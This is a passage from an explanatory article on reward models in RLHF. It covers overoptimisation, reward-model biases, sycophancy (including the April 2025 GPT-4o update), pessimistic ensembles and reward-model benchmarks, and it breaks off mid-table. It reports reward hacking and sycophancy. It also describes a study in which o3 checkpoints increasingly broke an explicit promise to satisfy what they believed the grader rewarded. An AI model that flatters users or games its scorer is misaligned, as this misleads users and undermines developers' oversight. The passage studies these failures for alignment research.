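| PPO, similar number of real actions | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, more real actions | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with the extra real attempts but no predictions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Learned action values instead of predicted results | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| WM-PPO, without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

On ALFWorld, several existing refinements of PPO came within about 2 points of WM-PPO. The evidence for WM-PPO is stronger on ScienceWorld, where the best of them trailed it by 6.5 points, though in a single run. WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO with a similar number of real actions, so it makes most sense when acting in the environment is slow or expensive.

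### When the simulation is wrong

All of these estimates inherit the errors of whatever supplies the next turn. In the preliminary ALFWorld test, the world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can bias both the policy and the critic, and that a single prediction doesn't represent uncertainty about what might happen. Checking against real outcomes reduces the effect of these errors, but it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Regularly retraining the world model also helps. Late in ScienceWorld training, the largest-gap comparisons agreed with real outcomes 88–93% of the time when the world model kept learning, and 53–64% when it stayed fixed.

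Liang and colleagues argue that errors in their world model do less harm than errors in a rater's expectations, because the chatbot can't influence the world model's errors and so has no incentive to distort them. Using the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes still gave a positive true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a model ten times as large. A chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. The team also compared the simulated customers with people in ten scenarios. The simulated preference matched the human majority in all ten, and the simulated actions matched people's 95% of the time. These were simple purchases, and the team expects longer chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations.

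Users are harder to simulate realistically in open conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note that language models playing users tend to be cooperative, clear and predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The team trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users but the same reward and training method. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users, and in a separate study with 283 people.

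| Simulated user in training | WildBench | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real opening message | 59.9% | |
| Model told to play a user with a given personality | 61.3% | |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The first assistant earned higher rewards with its simulated user, but real people liked it no better than the original. A larger fine-tuned simulator helped, but a larger role-playing one didn't clearly help. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because WildBench's requests come from the same collection as the simulator's training data, but the study with real people found a difference in the same direction. The differences were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and were not significant in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on how the user reacts.

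Wu and colleagues trained a model with a role-playing simulator and saw gains with real people. Their participants all had long conversations about writing a document, so the benefit may not extend to general use.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a simulator both to write the user's messages and to evaluate each assistant turn from the user's point of view. These evaluations could supply a score at every turn, but the score would then depend on the simulator's judgement as well as its behaviour.

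Suh and colleagues suggest checking an assistant with a user simulator that it didn't train with, which is cheaper than a study with people. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing ones.

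## What happens when a score is maximised

An assistant can earn ever higher rewards from a simulated user without becoming more useful to real people, and the same can happen with any imperfect score. A response may score highly because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both, so choosing the highest-scoring of many responses partly selects for error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term for auctions in which the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

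### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest score among ten responses averages 2.18, but the true quality of that response averages only 1.09. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero,

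expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winning score is error. Selecting the highest-scoring response still improves quality, and sampling more responses always improves it further, but quality rises by less than the score does.

Rare, large errors can make selection harmful. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer measures it exactly for 99% of responses. The other 1% are worthless, but the scorer rates them 10. This scorer still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly.

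| Responses sampled | Bell-curve errors: score | Bell-curve errors: true quality | Rare large errors: score | Rare large errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.70 | 0.36 |

There is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 responses is worthless but has a score of 10, in which case a worthless response is selected. On average, the selected response is worse than a single random response, although its score is 11 times as high.

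Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which kinds of error have which effect. Let u be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The expected true quality of the best of n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The highest-scoring of 64 sampled responses has a 47% chance of being in the top 1% of the model's responses by score, so the scorer's accuracy on the other 99% matters much less here than it does in a benchmark average.

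If true quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. With bell-curve errors, V(n) keeps rising towards the limit. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, it levels off below the limit. If extreme errors are more common still, a very high score carries almost no information about quality, and V(n) falls back towards the average quality of a random response. If the scorer's errors are instead largest on poor responses, V(n) can fall below that average.

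Real scorers rarely showed such a decline. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 responses per prompt, and the few clear declines were all in programming. They also tested four reward models on up to 256 solutions to each mathematics problem. None showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers to MATH problems, its accuracy peaked at 4 solutions per problem and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

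### The measured curves

In the founding study of overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the cost of asking people to rate responses throughout training by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

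They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 for n = 16 and 2.43 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold score fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α means faster initial improvement, and a larger β means that the scorer's errors reduce the gain sooner. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

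The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so d is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

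These curves measure disagreement between two reward models. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the gold score rises with length and the experiment doesn't detect the error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. Overoptimisation therefore also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

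Aouad and colleagues address a question that the 2022 experiments left open, which is how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. Ten times as much data therefore justifies increasing K by about 2.3. In best-of-n, where K is roughly log n − 1, that means sampling ten times as many responses. The rule assumes that quality follows a bell curve, and the team tested it only by selecting and reweighting fixed samples, not by training policies.

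Judges that write out their reasoning can also be overoptimised. In one story-writing run by Raychev and colleagues, the policy's rating from the reference judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. In a matching run that used a judge with no special training, the policy's rating peaked lower but was 542 at the same step. So which judge looks better depends on when the developer stops training the policy.

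### Errors that training amplifies

Length bias is the best-known error in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. An older model was no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it often chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models became more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and the correction seems to have gone too far.

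All five scorers also rated confident wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The next test measured agreement with the user. It included only questions that the scorer got right when the user expressed no opinion.

| Reward model | Favours agreement when the user is wrong | Favours agreement when the user is right |
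|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork (Qwen3-0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork (Qwen3-8B) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork (Llama-3.1-8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Allen Institute for AI (Llama-3.1-8B) | 58% | Over 99% |

Even the best scorer favoured the user's mistake about a quarter of the time on questions it could otherwise answer.

Formatting and style affected the scores too. Moving the correct option in a multiple-choice list changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the scorer. Scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

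Fein and colleagues reduced the errors involving length, uncertainty and position by finding a direction in the scorers' hidden states that tracked each one and subtracting it. On held-out mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the scorers less likely to give higher scores to responses that agreed with users who were right.

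Whether such an error changes a policy's behaviour depends on the responses the policy already writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that optimisation increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when agreeing responses are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses to a mistaken user agree with the mistake, and each scores 0.5 higher than any correction. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of agreeing responses by exp(0.5/β) before rescaling. Their share rises to 40% with β = 0.5 and to 97% with β = 0.1. If the original policy never agreed with the mistake, the share would stay at zero.

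Researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest.

Correcting one error can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter policy was trained using GRPO with a length penalty of 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The policy's responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training with the same reward model without the penalty left confidence and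 accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. To tell them apart, a developer has to optimise against the corrected score, then check the resulting responses for several errors at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

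### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether responses are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules and popular with users. The weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that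 together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 lower than an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 higher. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, flattery changes the total by −0.3(1 − w) + 0.6w, which is positive when w is above one third. The honest reply wins at any weight below that, and a slight increase past it reverses the choice. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

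OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users liked the new model in a trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. Those results were not an independent check, because the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

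### Policies that anticipate the grader

The policies discussed so far could have found their scorers' mistakes by trial and error. A person or a model can also exploit a scorer deliberately, by writing text to get a high score. An automatic judge that is reliable on ordinary responses may therefore be unreliable when the writer benefits from a high score. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

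*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training makes models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is hard to observe directly because a model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while company leaders valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

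Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
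| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on average when these conflicted with those of users or developers, although the trend varied between tests. Their choices between other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

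The trend comes from a single training run and doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. But a policy that reasons about what its grader rewards may do the same with a new scorer, in which case correcting the old scorer's errors would not remove the habit.

### Ensembles and pessimism

If several separately trained scorers disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong. A developer can average their scores, use the lowest one, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions or approximations of one formula:

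pessimistic score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average is over the scorers and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose three scorers give one response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first response has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.57. With β = 0.5, the pessimistic scores are 0.46 and 0.56, so the second response ranks higher.

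Combining the scores of several reward models can correct only errors that the models don't share. All five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues gave confident wrong answers higher scores than hesitant ones, so neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest would have corrected the order. Scoring every response with several models also takes more computation.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism to reduce overoptimisation in best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that provably prevents overoptimisation, but warns that this variant may be too cautious in practice.

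*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines policies that train first on a fixed dataset and then on their own new responses. It finds that keeping a policy closer to its starting point in the first stage can increase exploitation of the scorer's errors on unfamiliar responses in the second, even though this caution should make the second stage safer.

### Limiting drift and extreme scores

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards responses that the scorer hasn't been trained to score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty's effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, it increased the proxy score without improving the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

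For best-of-n, the developer can limit the number of samples. Under the assumptions of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true quality has a single peak as n increases, so the best n is easy to search for. Gui and colleagues choose a limit using responses with known correctness. If the highest-ranked responses to half of the prompts are worse than average, they cap n and test the cap on the other half. This check predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. It can't rule out a decline in quality when n is larger than the sample.

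Another defence limits the size of the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues that very high scores can lose their connection to quality and make a critic's training unstable. It replaces the raw score with

σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference. A lead of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88, a lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives almost exactly 1. The policy therefore has little reason to pursue extreme scores.

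With a fixed reference response, the order of the scores stays the same, so this doesn't help best-of-n. In reinforcement learning it limits how much any one error can add to the reward, but it doesn't correct smaller errors such as a half-point bonus for agreement.

### Refreshing the scorer

A developer can also collect new judgements on the policy's current responses, retrain the scorer and repeat the process. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds, instead of one, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Four rounds would therefore bring twice the benefit of two. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

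In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation became less severe with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth.

Training each new scorer on the judgements from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest round's. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

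New judgements correct a scorer only when the people giving them notice the problem. OpenAI believes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

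## How scoring models are tested

Developers train scorers because they cannot measure the true quality of a response directly, which also makes the scorers hard to test. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual test at the time as training a policy on the scores and evaluating its responses. This is expensive, and the result depends on the training algorithm and its settings as well as on the scorer. The evaluation also relies on human approval, as did the scorer's training labels, so raters can miss the same mistakes both times. A cheaper test uses a fixed set of responses with known labels.

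### Ranking accuracy

Each test example has a prompt x, a better response y⁺ and one or more worse responses y₁⁻ to y_K⁻. The scorer passes if the better response gets the highest score:

r(x, y⁺) > r(x, yₖ⁻) for every k from 1 to K

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoring model's ranking accuracy as the share of examples in which it ranks the responses correctly. Only the order of the scores matters, so a wrong ranking counts the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

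Adding worse responses makes the test harder. Random guessing picks the better response 50% of the time when there is one worse response and 25% of the time when there are three. If a scorer is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it scores the better response above all three worse ones only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Each prompt has two responses that differ in a subtle but verifiable way, such as a bug in a program. By late 2024, the best reward models scored above 94%, which left little room to tell them apart.

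*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Earlier benchmarks mostly took their prompts from existing tests of language models, which may make a scorer that predicts results on those same tests look more useful than it is. About 70% of the new prompts are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, and the team checked for overlap with 20 widely used tests. The team started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses.

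| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response worse | How the team established this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a false statement | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | The answer is wrong | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It wrongly helps or wrongly refuses | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked |
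| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly altered prompt | The team checked the method, not every example |
| Ties | 102 | It is wrong, while several others are right | Manual check |

Each prompt in the first five domains has one better response and three worse ones. The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a scorer should put every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.1 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.6, the order is correct, but the gap between "red" and "green" (0.9) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.5). Training on these scores would do more to make the policy always answer "red" than to stop it answering "brown".

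The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so one Ties question counts almost five times as much as one Focus question.

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 scorers. The leading ones scored 20 or more points lower on their benchmark than on the first RewardBench, partly because choosing among four responses is harder than choosing between two. Scores on the two benchmarks were also less closely correlated for other developers' scorers than for those the team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their scorers to the first benchmark.

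In the team's own training runs, a scorer's performance depended heavily on the model it was built from. On mathematics, scorers built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat scorers built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Eight of the 18 best scorers were trained on their data twice, so the usual advice to stop after one pass doesn't always hold.

### The standings in late 2026

The table shows four of the leading results that Malik and colleagues published, in percent.

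| Scorer | Overall | Mathematics | Factuality | Focus | Precise instructions | Ties | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 82.1 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 89.5 |

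Skywork's scorer, trained on the 26 million checked pairs, has the highest overall score, which *PoEM* (2026) still listed as 84.1 in September 2026. The instruction-following questions remain difficult. In November, *BiArbiter* (2026) reported that a 4-billion-parameter scorer got 44.4% on them, compared with 95.6% on Focus. Training had lowered that scorer's Ties score from 87.2% to 78.8%, which the paper attributes to sharper margins between responses.

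Newer language models have higher published scores, but often under easier rules. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits each example into three pairs and leaves out Ties. Under these rules, GPT-5 scored 93.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1%, although Gemini had put the right response first on only about 80% of the original four-response questions. *VERA* (2026) keeps the four responses but averages a judge's accuracy over four orderings. Its judges pick a single response, so their Ties results aren't comparable with scores that depend on margins. None of these results establishes a new leader under the official rules.

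An overall score can also hide a large drop in one category. *VERA* updated a 14-billion-parameter judge with newer preference data that did not focus on safety. The judge's average on RewardBench 2 rose from 67.1% to 67.4%, while its accuracy on Safety fell from 81.1% to 57.3%.

Rankings change between benchmarks as well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, compared scorers on several standard tests. Three older ones had almost the same average:

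| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RMB | JudgeBench | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 58.1 | 65.5 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 53.4 | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 72.0 | 63.8 | 61.9 |

The ranking on RewardBench 2 is the exact reverse of the ranking on the other two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 tests whether a response is correct or follows instructions, while RMB measures agreement with preferences. A developer therefore has to decide which matters for the intended use.

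### Calibration

A Bradley–Terry scorer ranks responses and predicts the probability that one will be preferred to another. It is calibrated if these probabilities match how often that happens, so that responses with a predicted 80% chance of being preferred are preferred about 80% of the time.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A program sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and computes

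error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose a scorer makes 60 predictions of 0.9, of which 45 come true, and 40 predictions of 0.6, of which 24 come true. The first group came true 75% of the time and the second 60%, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A scoring model can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration, or the reverse. If four responses score 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 0, the Plackett–Luce model gives the first a 67% chance of being best. Doubling the scores raises this to 92% without changing the order, so accuracy stays the same. A scoring model that gives every response the same score predicts 25% for each of four responses. It is perfectly calibrated on RewardBench 2's four-response questions, where one response in four is right, but it can't rank the responses.

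In *Calibrated Preference Learning* (May 2026), Thies, Bengs and colleagues measured how closely the two are related in practice. They converted the scores from the Bradley–Terry scorers on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard into probabilities for each set of four responses, then calculated the calibration error with ten bins. They left out the Ties subset, whose questions have several right answers.

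Better-calibrated scorers tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for the overall score. Among the domains, it was strong for Focus and Safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that the domains differ because a response can be partly on topic or partly safe, so a scorer's confidence can rise with the response's quality. But one small error makes a mathematics answer wrong, however good the rest is.

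The measure pools all the predictions in a bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A scorer could predict 0.7 for both mathematics and chat, be right 60% of the time on one and 80% on the other, and still look calibrated. Because the right answers in RewardBench 2 come mostly from checks of correctness, good calibration there means that a scorer's confidence matches its chance of being right, not that it predicts how often people would disagree. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on policy training to future work.

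### Testing a value function

A test of a value function compares its prediction for a prefix s with m, the average reward of K rollouts from that prefix:

test error = (predicted V(s) − m)²

Since m comes from a limited number of rollouts, even a perfect prediction would have some error. On average,

test error = (predicted V(s) − true V(s))² + variance of the reward / K

When rewards are 0 or 1, the variance of a single rollout's reward is at most 0.25. Estimating the expected reward from the average of eight rollouts therefore adds at most 0.031 to the measured squared error, and using 256 rollouts adds at most 0.001. In experiments by Manvi and colleagues, the in-context critic had a squared error of 0.12 in the middle third of a response, measured with eight rollouts, so at least about 0.09 of that came from errors in the critic's predictions.

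A fixed answer key goes out of date whenever the policy changes. The test should also include several prefixes from the same response, because otherwise a critic can do well just by learning which prompts are easy.

The right test for a step scorer depends on what its score means. Rollouts are suited to scores that predict success, and ProcessBench is suited to scores that indicate whether a step is correct.

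### Predicting the quality of the trained policy

A scorer's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of its best-of-n selections fairly well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 scorers to choose among 16 responses by the same 8-billion-parameter model, on seven tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The scorers' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. However, the scorers ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to obtain across that range than among a few good scorers.

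The results for reinforcement learning were much weaker. The team trained the same model with PPO using 17 scorers. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO-trained version from the same family averaged 60.3. Very weak scorers produced worse policies, but scorers that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to policies about as good as the DPO model. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these averages don't show which policies would have declined with further training.

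A mismatch between scorer and policy mattered more than accuracy. Performance dropped sharply when the scorer came from a different line of models than the policy or was trained on a different distribution of prompts. Some scorers with the highest benchmark results hardly helped. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a leading scorer's training recipe to a model related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the scorer itself.

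In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a scorer's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy in a synthetic setting. Scorers with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the way accuracy was measured strongly affected how well it predicted policy quality. They argue that this is because accuracy doesn't fully capture the potential for overoptimisation. Ma and colleagues call the discrepancy between accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap".

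### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

A generative judge writes down its reasons, so those can be tested too. Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. They then trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

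The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. In an example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge compares a sympathetic reply with one that lectures the user about the brain. The judge correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

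To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each test pair, then check whether a judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference. They call a right verdict with the wrong reason "spurious correctness". The fidelity score counts only verdicts that are right for the right reason:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of right verdicts that are spurious)

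| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious share | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Across the judges used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, had a correlation of 0.366 with the average quality of the resulting policies, while the correlation for fidelity was 0.947. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.382 for accuracy and 0.924 for fidelity.

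These figures come from only seven judges, and RRM-32B has a large influence on them. Without it, the published results give correlations with HelpSteer3 of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, but six judges are too few to establish a difference that small. The case for checking reasons therefore rests heavily on RRM-32B's collapse, warning signs of which could be seen in its fidelity but not in its accuracy.

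The measure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' explanations matched them. There may be more than one good reason to prefer a response, so a good explanation may differ from the reference. Gemini's own explanations are likely to agree with its references, and it had the lowest spurious share of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3.

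Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge with two different rewards. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised its accuracy to 75.5%, but also raised the spurious share from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reason were right gave 76.3% accuracy and a spurious share of 29.2%. On eight tests, policies trained with the first judge averaged 59.4, and those trained with the second averaged 61.7.

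### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Even a scorer that ranks every response correctly can work poorly for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that learning is slow when the scorer gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, change a response's probability according to its advantage. If all the scores are close to their average, all the advantages are close to zero.

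We can calculate the effect in the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which the policy converts into a probability. Under policy gradient,

rate of change of the logit of y = π(y) × A(y)

With advantages A from the scorer and A_true from true quality, the expected true quality initially rises at the rate

Σ π(y)² × A(y) × A_true(y), summed over all responses

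The table applies this to the three egg responses, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true qualities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Scorer | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 0.0264 |
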